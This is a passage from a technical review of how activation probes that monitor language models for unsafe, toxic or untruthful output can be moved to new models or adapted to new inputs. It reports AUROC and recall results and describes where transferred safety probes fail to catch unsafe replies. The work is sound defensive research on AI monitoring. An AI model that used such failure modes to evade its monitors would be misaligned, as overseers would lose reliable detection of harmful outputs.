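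This works if the two models arrange texts in similar ways, because rotating a whole activation space or rescaling it evenly leaves all angles unchanged. For example, a text at (1, 1) is 45 degrees from anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any rotation preserves those angles. Uneven stretching changes them. If the new model multiplies the second coordinate by ten, the text moves to (1, 10) and the second anchor to (0, 10), so the angles become 84 and 6 degrees. A frozen anchored probe can't undo this stretching, although a fitted linear map could.

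Bakker and Louizos also avoid matching layers. They join the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates has a vector of 131,072 numbers. They don't rescale the layers first, so the layers with the largest activations influence the angles most. Because the arccosine isn't linear, the developer can't fold the angles into a single weight vector, as they could with a linear map. With 600 anchors, scoring a token takes about 79 million multiplications, which is only about 1% of what a model with 8 billion parameters needs to process the token.

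The experiments used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For the safety tasks, each model answered 1,000 prompts from each of two safety research collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and the probes had to predict that label from the model's activations during the reply. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes had to predict which of two answers was correct before the model chose one. The anchors were 600 training prompts for each safety task and 300 for TruthfulQA.

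| Average AUROC | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the target model | 0.965 | 0.886 | 0.894 |
| Anchored probe, trained on the target model | 0.949 | 0.875 | 0.891 |
| Anchored probe from another model | 0.811 | 0.816 | 0.725 |
| Anchored probe from the most reliable other model | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.731 |

Replacing activations with angles reduces performance only slightly within one model, so almost all of the loss comes from moving the probe to a different model. The last row shows how much a developer gains from having labels on several older models. For each target, Bakker and Louizos took the five probes from the other models, tested each on the remaining four source models and used the one that did best. This requires no target labels and helps avoid poor sources. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral had an AUROC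 of 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.429.

Selected probes reportedly keep at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC on average across the datasets for each type of task. They kept 90% on Toxic-chat, 81% on BeaverTails and 59% on TruthfulQA. Recall fell more sharply. At a 10% false-positive rate, the probes caught 64% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, down from 82%, and 53% on Toxic-chat, down from 66%. On easier tasks, such as general-knowledge and science questions, moved probes came within 0.006 of the AUROC of anchored probes trained on the target.

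On the multiple-choice tasks, 100 anchors worked about as well as 400, and on TruthfulQA slightly better (0.759 versus 0.727). The anchors' subject may matter more than their number, but all of them came from the same datasets as the probe's training texts, so these results don't show how well Wikipedia sentences would work.

Anchored probes can also keep working after some updates to a single model. After refusal fine-tuning of two Qwen models, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC, while anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. The benefit may come from joining the layers, because anchored probes on single layers of the 7-billion-parameter model lost more than ordinary ones.

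### When the signal is there but the moved probe misses it

The low TruthfulQA average is largely due to Llama-3.2-3B. The model's own probe is strong on this task, but probes moved to it from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464. The model answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, moved probes worked better on models that answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

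A possible explanation is that the moved probes partly detect which answer the model is about to choose. An accurate model nearly always chooses the correct answer, but Llama-3.2-3B often doesn't. Probes trained to predict the model's choice had AUROCs of at least 0.98 after being moved, so the models do represent this choice in a shared form. Bakker and Louizos did not test whether the truth probes relied on this signal.

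Within the Llama 3 family, probes transferred far better from a small model to a large one than from large to small. On questions from the MMLU knowledge test, a probe from the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of that model's own probe. A probe from the large model had an AUROC of only 0.505 on the small one, whose own probe reached 0.682. A developer may therefore be able to build a probe on a small model, with less compute, and use it on a large one from the same family.

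Probes can transfer well to a model on one task and poorly on another. On multiple-choice questions, probes moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an average AUROC of 0.944. Another set of probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem whether the final answer would be correct. These had an AUROC of 0.780 when moved between four other models but 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS, where a probe trained on that model had 0.787. GPT-OSS was the only model in this test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts, but it differs from the others in too many ways to tell whether this design caused the poor transfer.

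Moving the safety probes to newer models gave mixed results.

| Target model | BeaverTails, moved | BeaverTails, target-trained | Toxic-chat, moved | Toxic-chat, target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails figures are rough because these models gave unsafe replies to only 1.0 to 4.8% of the prompts, which leaves about two to ten unsafe replies in a test set of 200. On Toxic-chat, where about one reply in ten was unsafe, the probes transferred well to OLMo, but the result for Gemma varied widely between runs.

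Bakker and Louizos tried to predict such failures without labels. They hypothesized that probes would transfer better between models that arrange the anchors more similarly, but this similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of the moved probes. Other similarity measures were no more reliable, so a developer can't confirm that a moved probe works by comparing the geometry of the two models.

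Results were worse when the data changed along with the model. Safety probes selected on the older models had an AUROC of 0.651 when moved from BeaverTails on one model to Toxic-chat on another, and 0.796 in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, the mathematics probes reached 0.705 after a change of both model and data, while ordinary probes that stayed on the same model reached 0.630. Anchored probes may therefore have learned less that is specific to one dataset than ordinary probes did, at least in mathematics.

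### A common space that new models can join

Connecting ten models directly to one another takes 90 linear maps, one for each direction between each pair. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead connect each model to a common space, so ten models need only ten connections (*One Adapter Pair per Model*). They built a 3,072-dimensional space from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B.

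Each model has an encoder that turns its activations into points in the common space and a decoder that turns such points back into activations. Both combine a linear map for that model with a small neural network shared by all models. Training adjusts them to meet three conditions:

- An activation that passes through a model's encoder and decoder should come out nearly unchanged.
- A point encoded by one model should decode into another model's activation for the same text.
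- Encodings of the same text by different models should lie closer together than encodings of different texts.

The four models divide text into tokens differently, so Kim and colleagues used only positions where a token ends in all four. They collected 1.42 million such positions from about 119,000 documents, with no labels.

Adding a fifth model requires fitting only that model's two linear maps, an encoder and a decoder, while everything else stays frozen. The encoder should place each text near the average of the four existing models' encodings of it, and the decoder should recover the new model's own activations. Existing probes in the common space do not change.

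The researchers trained one probe for each of nine concepts, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, on the pooled encodings from the four models. These probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on the four models, about the same as separate probes trained on each model's own activations (0.963). On OLMo-2-7B, which was added afterwards, the same probes averaged 0.959. The bias probe was the weakest, with 0.853 on OLMo compared with 0.956 to 0.988 on the original four.

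The high average is limited evidence that the probes transfer well. For four of the concepts, the positive and negative texts came from different collections. The toxicity probe, for example, had to tell toxic online comments from news articles, so its AUROC of 1.000 may reflect the type of text rather than its toxicity. No probe was trained on OLMo for comparison, so the performance lost in the move is also unknown.

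Kim and colleagues also first excluded incompatible models. They fitted a ridge map from each model to Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often a mapped activation was closest to Llama's activation for the same text among 4,096 candidates. Every model scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the high-scoring ones. A developer can run this check without labels before trying any kind of map. A low score is a good reason to stop, but a high score does not indicate whether a particular concept will transfer, as the drop for bias shows.

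OLMo's maps used 100,000 text positions by default, but far fewer were enough to match texts between models. The correct text ranked first in 88 to 90% of cases with 3,000 positions, and in 99.6% with 10,000, which is roughly 800 documents at about twelve positions each. The method also standardises each model's activations beforehand, using statistics that Kim and colleagues estimated from about 200,000 positions. These statistics can be estimated using the new model alone, but they require more text than the 10,000 positions needed for matching.

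### Learning which layers correspond

Linear maps and the common space both require choosing which layers to pair, and researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learn the correspondence from data. To reconstruct one layer of the old model, their method takes a weighted average of all layers of the new model, with weights that depend on the text. A small network shared by all layers then converts the result into the old model's coordinates, where the old probe can score it.

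The mapping was trained on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The learned weights mostly matched layers by depth, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers in the other model. Limiting each layer to a single layer in the other model made the reconstruction worse on every retrieval measure. Learned weights also did better than fixed pairs of layers at equal relative depth when the rest of the method stayed the same. On a measure of how often a reconstructed activation matches the right text, they raised the score from 0.73 to 0.83 for models of similar size and from 0.69 to 0.81 for mappings from a smaller model to a larger one.

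Reconstructing whole activations more accurately may not improve a probe much, since the probe uses only one direction. However, Sudakov and colleagues report that a hallucination probe transferred better with their method than with any alternative they tried. Other evidence suggests that the exact layer often matters little. In the models Sadeghi and Becker studied, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 among probes trained at tested depths three eighths of the way up or higher. Bakker and Louizos found that choosing the best single layer on the source models gave no consistent advantage over joining all layers. A developer can therefore start with equal relative depth and try learned weights if the result is poor, particularly when the models differ greatly in depth.

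### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Unlabelled text | Access needed | Accuracy after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 12,800 short texts | One layer of both models, on the same texts | Keeps 81–91% of above-chance AUROC |
| Anchors | 100–600 texts from the task | All layers of both models, on the anchors | Keeps 59–90% on the three datasets above |
| Common space | 1.4 million positions to build it, then 10,000–100,000 per new model | One layer of each model | Average AUROC 0.959, versus 0.966 on the original models |
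| Learned layer weights | About 1,000 conversations | All layers of both models, on the same texts | Better than fixed layers for a hallucination probe |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ. Even the two studies that used TruthfulQA gave their probes different tasks. Sadeghi and Becker's probe assessed whether a complete answer was true, while Bakker and Louizos's predicted which of two answers was right. All these results also measure only how well a probe ranks examples, so the developer still has to set a new threshold.

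Practical constraints are a better guide to choosing a method. If an ordinary probe's training data are gone, the developer needs a method that can reuse the probe unchanged. The linear map, the learned layer weights and the common space can all do this. With the common space, the old model's decoder turns the new model's encodings into activations that the old probe can score. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this approach with a tool that describes activations in words. The linear map is the simplest of the three and adds no computation when the monitor runs. Anchored probes must be trained as anchored probes from the start, so they suit developers who expect to change models often.

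Anchors are also useful when two organisations can't share their models. A supplier can send the anchor texts and the finished probe to a customer, who computes the angles privately. The common space takes by far the most work to build and is worthwhile only for a developer with many models and many probes.

### Retraining on the old labels

A developer who still has the original labelled texts should usually retrain on them rather than move the probe, as after an update, provided the labels describe the texts themselves. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the probes trained on the new model used 2,944 labelled answers for truthfulness and 1,000 labelled reviews for sentiment. Running those through the new model takes less computation than running 12,800 texts through both models to fit a map, and the retrained probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the moved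 ones. In Bakker and Louizos's test on TruthfulQA, an ordinary probe retrained on about 490 questions scored 0.894, while a moved anchored probe scored 0.731 with 300 anchors and 0.759 with 100.

If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, the developer needs new ones. Collecting them may take little effort if a program can judge the new model's answers. Bakker and Louizos graded solutions automatically and used Llama Guard to label replies, so generating the text took more resources than labelling it. For mathematics, a moved probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on 2,000 new labels (0.780 versus 0.779). However, the failure on GPT-OSS shows the risk of relying on a moved probe without checking it.

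Moving a probe is most valuable when people have to judge the new model's behaviour, because those labels are expensive. Results are encouraging for Sadeghi and Becker's probe, which detects questions that a model can't answer. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions these were (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but moved probes still kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance AUROC when scored against the new model's own answers. On most of the unanswerable questions, the model said it didn't know, so the probes mainly learned to predict when a model would decline to answer, which may be easier than predicting a confident mistake.

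If a developer can label only a few of the new model's answers, they will learn the most from questions where the two models behave differently, because a moved probe that copies the old probe's classifications will get exactly these wrong.

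## Adapting to new inputs with unlabelled data

When the inputs change but the model doesn't, a developer has no paired activations to fit a map, but usually has an unlabelled sample of the new texts. They can use this sample to estimate the target's average activation and total covariance, then adjust the probe by matching the source data to one or both.

### Re-centring on the target's average

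Let μ_S and μ_T be the average activations of the source and the target. Re-centring replaces h with h − μ_T + μ_S before the probe scores it, so the score becomes

w·h + b + w·(μ_S − μ_T).

The re-centred score differs from the old score only by a constant, so re-centring a linear probe is equivalent to moving its threshold and can't change the AUROC. In the earlier example, the first coordinate of every text rose by 1 and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 9%. Re-centring brings the rate back to 1%.

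*NEO* (2025), a study of image recognition, compared a vision model's embeddings of clean images with those of corrupted copies and found shifts that many images shared. For some corruptions, such as altered contrast, the coordinate that changed most in 95% of images came from the same set of about 20, out of 768. Re-centring can remove a shift that is the same for every input. New text traffic may lack such a shared shift, because it consists of different texts rather than corrupted copies of the old ones.

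If the sample is small, the estimated average is noisy, and correcting a tiny shift can do more harm than good. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, calculated where the balance lies. They assumed two equally common classes with normally distributed scores, averages of −μ and μ, and a standard deviation of σ within each class. If all scores shift by δ, re-centring on n unlabelled scores reduces the error rate only when the size of δ exceeds approximately

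√(μ² + σ²) / √n.

For a probe with an AUROC of 0.93, the standard error of the average score is 0.14 within-class standard deviations with 100 texts and 0.05 with 1,000. A shift of 0.14 would raise a false-positive rate of 1% to only 1.4%, so a few hundred texts are enough to keep this sampling error small.

A change in the share of positives causes a more serious problem. Suppose the class averages start at −1 and 1, the standard deviation within each class is 1, and the average of all scores falls from 0 to −0.5. This could happen because every score fell by 0.5, or because the share of positives dropped from 50% to 25% and nothing else changed. In the first case, the threshold that makes the fewest errors falls from 0 to −0.5. In the second, it rises to 0.55 because positives are rarer, so lowering it by re-centring is the wrong correction.

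Jhawar and Wang prove that re-centring on the exact average always increases the error rate in the second case, and that no method using only the average can distinguish the two cases. The variance of the scores, which is 2 in the first case and 1.75 in the second, could help distinguish them, but only if the variance within each class has stayed the same. In the second case, leaving the threshold unchanged keeps the false-positive rate fixed, because the harmless scores haven't moved.

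### Matching the covariance

Changing the probe's direction requires knowing more about the new inputs than their average. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed correlation alignment (CORAL), which transforms the labelled source data so that their covariance matches the target's. They tested it on object recognition in new kinds of images and sentiment classification in new kinds of text.

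Let C_S and C_T be the total covariances of the source and the target. The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the original when multiplied by itself. Multiplying the source activations by C_S^(−1/2) whitens them, which means that every direction then has variance 1:

C_S^(−1/2) C_S C_S^(−1/2) = I.

Multiplying the result by C_T^(1/2) recolours it, giving it the covariance C_T^(1/2) I C_T^(1/2) = C_T. The whole map is therefore

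A = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2).

In practice, the developer takes four steps:

1. Subtract the source average from the source activations and the target average from the target activations.
2. Compute both covariances and add a constant λ to their diagonals, so that the inverse exists.
3. Multiply every source activation by A.
4. Retrain the probe on the transformed activations with their original labels.

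Sun and colleagues' computation took less than a minute on a laptop with 795 source examples, 2,817 target examples and 4,096 coordinates. They used λ = 1 and found that smaller values made little difference. However, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between language models, so a developer should standardise the activations first.

Sun and colleagues advise against whitening both datasets and training the probe on the whitened source, because the two datasets probably vary along different sets of directions. They also got better results by moving the source data to the target than by moving the target data to the source.

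If the labelled activations are gone but the developer has kept C_S, they can transform the weights instead:

w_new = C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(1/2) w.

These weights give each transformed activation the same score the old weights gave the original activation. Retraining an unregularised discriminant would produce the same direction.

Many maps turn one covariance into the other, and CORAL picks one without using paired examples. It uses symmetric square roots, which keep the transformed activations close to the originals. This choice also implies that the difference between the classes stretches in the same way as the rest of the activations, which may be false.

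In the two-coordinate example with swapped variances, the mean difference stays the same, but the frozen discriminant's AUROC falls to 0.65. CORAL stretches the first coordinate and shrinks the second, which changes the source's mean difference from (2, 2) to about (5.7, 0.8). The retrained discriminant therefore still gives the first coordinate too much weight, and its AUROC is only 0.74.

A developer can instead keep the source's mean difference and take only the covariance from the target:

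w = C_T⁻¹Δμ.

This is the recomputed discriminant described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.93. If the new inputs had also stretched the class difference, CORAL's assumption would have been better. The developer can't tell from unlabelled data which assumption holds, so they need some labelled target texts to compare the two probes.

### Adapting PLDA's two covariance matrices

Speaker-recognition engineers can't estimate PLDA's between-speaker and within-speaker matrices separately from unlabelled recordings, so they adopted CORAL. They can transform the labelled source embeddings with CORAL's matrix A and retrain PLDA. Lee, Wang and Koshinaka (2018) point out in *The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA* that this amounts to replacing each PLDA matrix Φ with AΦAᵀ. Their method, CORAL+, treats these replacements only as estimates and combines them with the source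 matrices.

For each matrix Φ, let S = AΦAᵀ be the estimate for the target. CORAL+ finds a matrix B such that BᵀΦB = I and BᵀSB = E, where E is diagonal. Each diagonal entry of E is the ratio of the estimated target variance to the source variance along one direction. The adapted matrix is

Φ⁺ = Φ + β B⁻ᵀ max(0, E − I) B⁻¹,

where β is between 0 and 1 and sets how far the model moves towards the target. The maximum lets variances grow but not shrink. For example, suppose the source variance along one direction is 4 and the estimate for the target is 9. With β = 0.8, the value Lee and colleagues used, the new variance is 4 + 0.8 × (9 − 4) = 8. If the estimate were 1, the variance would stay at 4.

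This rule is useful because a small sample often contains too few speakers and microphones to show all the variation the system will meet in use. It would also make sense for a discriminant probe, where a new source of noise could lower a coordinate's weight but a lack of variety in the sample wouldn't raise it.

Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, includes a variant that works on the total covariance. It finds the directions in which the target data varies more than the source model predicts, then splits the excess across the between-speaker and within-speaker matrices in proportions the engineer chooses. Suppose the source model has a variance of 4 between speakers and 1 within a speaker, and the target's total variance is 9 instead of 5. If the engineer assigns 25% of the excess to the between-speaker variance and 75% to the within-speaker variance, they become 5 and 4. Unlabelled data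 can't show whether that split is right. Wang and colleagues note that the Kaldi method guarantees only that the total variance doesn't shrink, while CORAL+ guarantees this for each matrix.

In *The CORAL++ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2022) return to transforming the embeddings but estimate the target covariance differently. They assume that its largest eigenvalues (the variances along its main directions) are reliable and that the small ones are mostly noise. They rescale the eigenvalues to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then raise every value below 0.5 to 0.5. Most directions therefore get the same variance, and only the few strongest keep their relative sizes. They then recolour the embeddings as in CORAL.

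### Results in speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs speaker recognition evaluations (SRE) that test this kind of adaptation. The training speech was mostly English, while the test speech was in Tagalog and Cantonese in 2016 and Tunisian Arabic in 2018 and 2019. The table gives equal error rates, in per cent, for ordinary PLDA.

| Evaluation and study | Unlabelled recordings | No adaptation | CORAL | Kaldi | CORAL+ |
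|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE'16, Lee and colleagues, 2018 | About 2,300 | 9.94 | 6.31 | 6.57 | 6.30 |
| SRE'18, Lee and colleagues, 2018 | About 2,300 | 7.47 | 6.42 | 6.48 | 5.80 |
| SRE'16, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 2,272 | 5.84 | 4.03 | 4.04 | 4.01 |
| SRE'18, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 13,451 | 6.18 | 4.31 | 4.20 | 4.31 |

CORAL+ reduced the error rate by 22 to 37%, and the other methods usually did almost as well. On SRE'18, Wang and colleagues also trained a PLDA model directly on the 13,451 target recordings with their speaker labels. Its error rate was 4.52%, slightly higher than the rates of the three methods that did not use those labels. The recordings came from only 188 speakers, probably too few to learn how voices differ in general.

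The benefit is smaller if the system already corrects for the new conditions in another way. *A Generalized Framework for Domain Adaptation of PLDA in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Okabe and colleagues, 2020) used a very similar system on SRE'18 but also normalised the system's scores with 2,332 unlabelled target recordings. The error rate before adaptation was only 4.38%, and CORAL+ lowered it to 3.95%, a relative reduction of 10%.

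The rule that variances may grow but not shrink made the most difference when the target sample varied less or the model was less standard. The SRE'18 recordings that Lee and colleagues used varied less than those from SRE'16. Removing the rule raised their error rate from 5.80% to 6.33% on SRE'18, and from 6.30% to 6.51% on SRE'16. Wang and colleagues also tested heavy-tailed PLDA, which allows for more extreme embeddings than a normal distribution does. On SRE'16, plain CORAL raised this model's error rate slightly, from 5.49% to 5.64%, while methods with the rule lowered it to between 4.66% and 4.96%.

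Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method. Speaker-recognition systems often reduce the number of coordinates before applying PLDA. Wang and colleagues found that CORAL's error rate on SRE'16 was 4.03% when they chose the reduced coordinates using the original embeddings, but 5.67%, almost as high as without adaptation, when they used the transformed embeddings. A probe developer who selects coordinates before training should therefore try selecting them both before and after the transformation, if they have labels to compare the results.

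In the CORAL++ experiments, plain CORAL did not help. With 17,524 unlabelled recordings, the error rate on SRE'19 was 5.16% without transforming the embeddings, 5.21% with CORAL and 4.72% with CORAL++. Li and colleagues had already adapted PLDA with CORAL+ in all three systems, which left plain CORAL less to correct. But when they compared embeddings by the angle between them instead of using PLDA, CORAL still raised the error rate, from 5.93% to 6.20%, while CORAL++ lowered it to 4.99%.

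Much of the advantage of CORAL++ may come from stronger regularisation. When Li and colleagues raised negative eigenvalues only to zero and increased the constant λ from 0.1 to 2, the error rate fell from 5.80% to 4.80%, close to their best result. So λ can matter a lot, unlike in the image experiments of Sun and colleagues. Li and colleagues compared all these settings on the evaluation recordings, though the best settings were similar on SRE'18 and SRE'19.

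CORAL++ needed far less data than was available. Its error rate was 4.80% with a random 10% of the recordings (about 1,750), compared with 4.72% with all of them. The embeddings had 512 coordinates, so this is roughly 3.4 recordings per coordinate. As a rough guide, a probe on 4,096 coordinates would need about 14,000 unlabelled texts at the same ratio, which a busy service can collect quickly.

None of these methods can teach a model a distinction it never learned. Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2022), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification with Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested them against synthetic, converted and replayed voices that imitate a real user. Adapting with CORAL on 2,580 genuine recordings from 20 speakers lowered the error rate for ordinary impostors from 1.43% to 1.04%, but raised it for synthetic and converted voices from 35.6% to 37.3%. Adding fake recordings to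 the adaptation data reduced the latter to 36.0%, still slightly above the rate without adaptation. For replayed recordings, CORAL+ lowered the error rate from 40.0% to 37.9%. A probe that has never learned to recognise a new kind of deception is similarly unlikely to learn it from the covariance of unlabelled texts.

### Pseudo-labels from clustering

Engineers can also try to recover the missing labels. In speaker recognition, they start with every unlabelled recording in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the most similar clusters. They then treat each final cluster as one speaker, estimate the two PLDA matrices, and average them with the source model's matrices.

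In *Autoencoder based Domain Adaptation for Speaker Recognition under Insufficient Channel Information*, Shon, Mun and colleagues (2017) show that this can fail even if every cluster is correct. Their target data contained 25,640 calls from 3,787 speakers, but each speaker had used only one phone number. The source matrices gave an error rate of 5.66%, while matrices estimated from the target calls with the true speaker labels gave 9.34%. Averaging the two sets of matrices gave 6.55%, still worse than using the source matrices alone.

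The calls captured how a voice varies on one phone but not between phones. With a fuller set of labelled calls, averaging 2.8 phone numbers per speaker, the error rate was 2.33%. With the restricted calls, Shon and colleagues lowered the error rate to 4.50% by training a neural network to make the source embeddings resemble those from the calls. A sample of text traffic can also miss variation, for instance if it all comes from one customer or one week.

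Clustering is less suitable for a probe, because unlabelled texts are more likely to group by language, topic or format than by harmfulness. A developer could instead label the target texts with the old probe and train a new probe on those labels. But if the target activations are normally distributed as a whole, the new probe will be the same as the old one. The texts that the old probe flags then differ on average from the rest along C_T w, where C_T is the covariance of the target activations and w is the old probe's direction, so the discriminant is C_T⁻¹C_T w = w. These labels can improve the direction only if the texts form distinct groups that correspond to the concept.

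### Covariance alignment applied to probes

Jafar and colleagues tested CORAL on their probes for wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B. They trained each probe on all but one of the collections for a task, using 250 coordinates. They then adapted it to the remaining collection with 97 to 99 unlabelled prompts that were separate from the test questions. The table gives the medical results for coordinates ranked on the pooled data.

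| Medical collection | Wrong answers in the test | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRedQA | 8 of 130 | 0.539 | 0.819 |
| HealthCareMagic | 19 of 130 | 0.494 | 0.560 |
| AskD-English | 10 of 130 | 0.496 | 0.543 |
| iCliniq | 8 of 130 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| OpenMedQA | 93 of 130 | 0.679 | 0.699 |
| MedQA-open | 74 of 130 | 0.631 | 0.641 |
| MedQuAD | 42 of 131 | 0.759 | 0.741 |
| MedicationQA | 30 of 129 | 0.768 | 0.736 |
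| AfriMed-QA | 35 of 130 | 0.843 | 0.762 |
| Average | | 0.657 | 0.691 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from MedRedQA, a collection of patients' questions from an online forum. The other eight collections gained an average of only 0.004. The gain on MedRedQA is large enough to rule out chance, but its size is very uncertain (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43) because the test contains just eight wrong answers.

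Alignment tended to raise AUROC on collections where the probe was weak and lower it where the probe already worked. AUROC fell on the three medical collections where it was initially highest and on all five reading-comprehension collections, whose average dropped from 0.807 to 0.793. Some of this pattern may be chance, since MedRedQA and AfriMed-QA are the only individual collections with changes clearly different from zero. A developer without labels would still have difficulty deciding whether to use alignment, because they don't know whether the frozen probe is working.

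The other results are no more encouraging. On the medical collections, average precision (the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, averaged over thresholds) fell from 0.440 to 0.427, even though AUROC rose. When Jafar and colleagues started from coordinates that were similarly useful in every source, CORAL raised the medical AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.697, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Early stopping had reached 0.691 without any target data.

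CORAL also didn't help when the task changed. Applying it to all 2,560 coordinates lowered the average AUROC from 0.500 to 0.460 for medical probes tested on reading comprehension, and from 0.489 to 0.476 for reading comprehension probes tested on the medical task.

Jafar and colleagues also tested whether a kernel-based distance between source and target activations, which needs no labels, could predict how much performance a probe would lose in transfer. Across the nine medical collections, the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few collections. A large distance is therefore not a reliable sign that a probe needs adapting.

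The small number of prompts may explain some of the losses. A covariance estimated from 97 prompts can describe variation in at most 96 directions, so the prompts gave no information about the other 154 directions in a space of 250 coordinates. The study had about 0.4 prompts per coordinate, while the smallest CORAL++ experiment had 3.4 recordings per coordinate. The study did not test whether several thousand prompts would make alignment reliable for probes.

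### When positives are rarer in the target

Even with unlimited unlabelled data, covariance alignment can go wrong if the share of positives, p, changes, because the difference between the class means, Δμ, contributes p(1 − p)ΔμΔμᵀ to the total covariance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 if half the texts are positive and 0.0099 if 1% are. Developers often train on balanced data and deploy on traffic in which harmful texts are rare, so this contribution almost disappears. CORAL then shrinks the source data to match the lower variance, even if the activations within each class are distributed as before.

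In an example that considers only scores, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 gives harmless texts an average score of 0 and harmful texts an average of 2.06, with a variance of 1 within each class. The total variance is 1 + 0.25 × 2.06² = 2.06 in a balanced source dataset and 1 + 0.0099 × 2.06² = 1.04 in traffic with 1% harmful texts. Scaling the source scores to match the variance of the traffic multiplies each one by √(1.04/2.06) = 0.71.

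If the developer then sets the threshold for 1% false positives on the shrunken source scores, the probe flags 5% of harmless texts in the real traffic. Subtracting the average from each dataset first, as CORAL normally requires, raises the false-positive rate to 17%. This happens for the same reason that a probe gets worse when a developer recomputes its averages on ordinary traffic after an update.

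The ranking degrades less. In the original two-coordinate example, with variances of 1 and 16, CORAL changes the mean difference from (2, 2) to about (1.40, 1.71) when the share of harmful texts falls from 50% to 1%. The difference shrinks more in the clean coordinate because the class difference accounted for half of that coordinate's variance. CORAL also shrinks the noise there, so a retrained discriminant keeps its AUROC of 0.93, while the AUROC of the plain mean difference falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

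This problem probably doesn't explain the losses in the Gemma-3 study. The share of wrong answers ranged from 6% to 72% across medical collections, but AfriMed-QA, which lost the most, had 27%, the same as the overall average. MedRedQA, which gained the most, had 6%. These probes also separated the classes weakly, so the class difference contributed little to the total variance. The problem could reduce performance more for a strong probe on traffic with few harmful texts.

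A developer who knows roughly how common positives are in the target can avoid the distortion by weighting the labelled source texts to match that share before computing the source average and covariance. A rough estimate is enough, since p(1 − p) is 0.001 at 0.1% positives and 0.02 at 2%, both tiny compared with 0.25 at 50%. Allowing variances to grow but not shrink would also help when positives become rarer, but not when they become more common. The formula w = C_T⁻¹Δμ gives the probe the same direction at any share of positives, provided the source's mean difference still holds in the target.

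## Combining old data with a few new labels

Unlabelled data can't show how the difference between harmful and harmless texts has changed, so a developer may eventually have to label some target texts. A new probe trained on only 20 or 50 labelled texts usually works badly. It is better to use the new labels to correct the old probe, or the averages and covariances it was computed from.

### Why a fresh fit fails

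A covariance matrix in D dimensions is symmetric, so it has D(D + 1)/2 free entries. *Covariance Regularization for Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Peng, Shao and colleagues, 2022) uses this count to explain why PLDA needs so many speakers. The paper's voice embeddings have 192 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has 18,528 free entries. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the matrix has about 8.4 million. Fifty labelled texts, with one activation each, provide only 204,800 numbers, or about one for every 41 entries.

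Even a single variance is hard to estimate from so little data. With ten normally distributed values, the estimate is typically off by 47%. *An MAP Estimation for Between-Class Variance* (Han, Cai and colleagues, 2021) shows in a simulation that the error is even larger when extreme values are common, as they are in voice embeddings.

With fewer texts than coordinates, the estimated covariance is also zero in most directions. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as a result, when λ approaches zero the regularised discriminant (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ keeps only the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to every direction in which labelled texts of the same class vary.

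Suppose the labelled sample has two harmless texts at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and two harmful ones at (3, 0.1) and (5, 0.1). The first coordinate separates the classes by 4, with a variance of 1 within each class. The second separates them by 0.1, which could easily be a coincidence, but its variance within each class is zero. With λ = 0.0001, the weights are about (4, 1,000), so the probe relies mostly on the second coordinate. With λ = 0.5, the average variance per coordinate, the weights are a sensible (2.7, 0.2). Real activations have thousands of directions in which such coincidences can occur.

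### Pooling the two datasets

The simplest remedy is to train on the source and target texts together, with extra weight on the target. The developer minimises

(total loss on source texts) + γ × (total loss on target texts).

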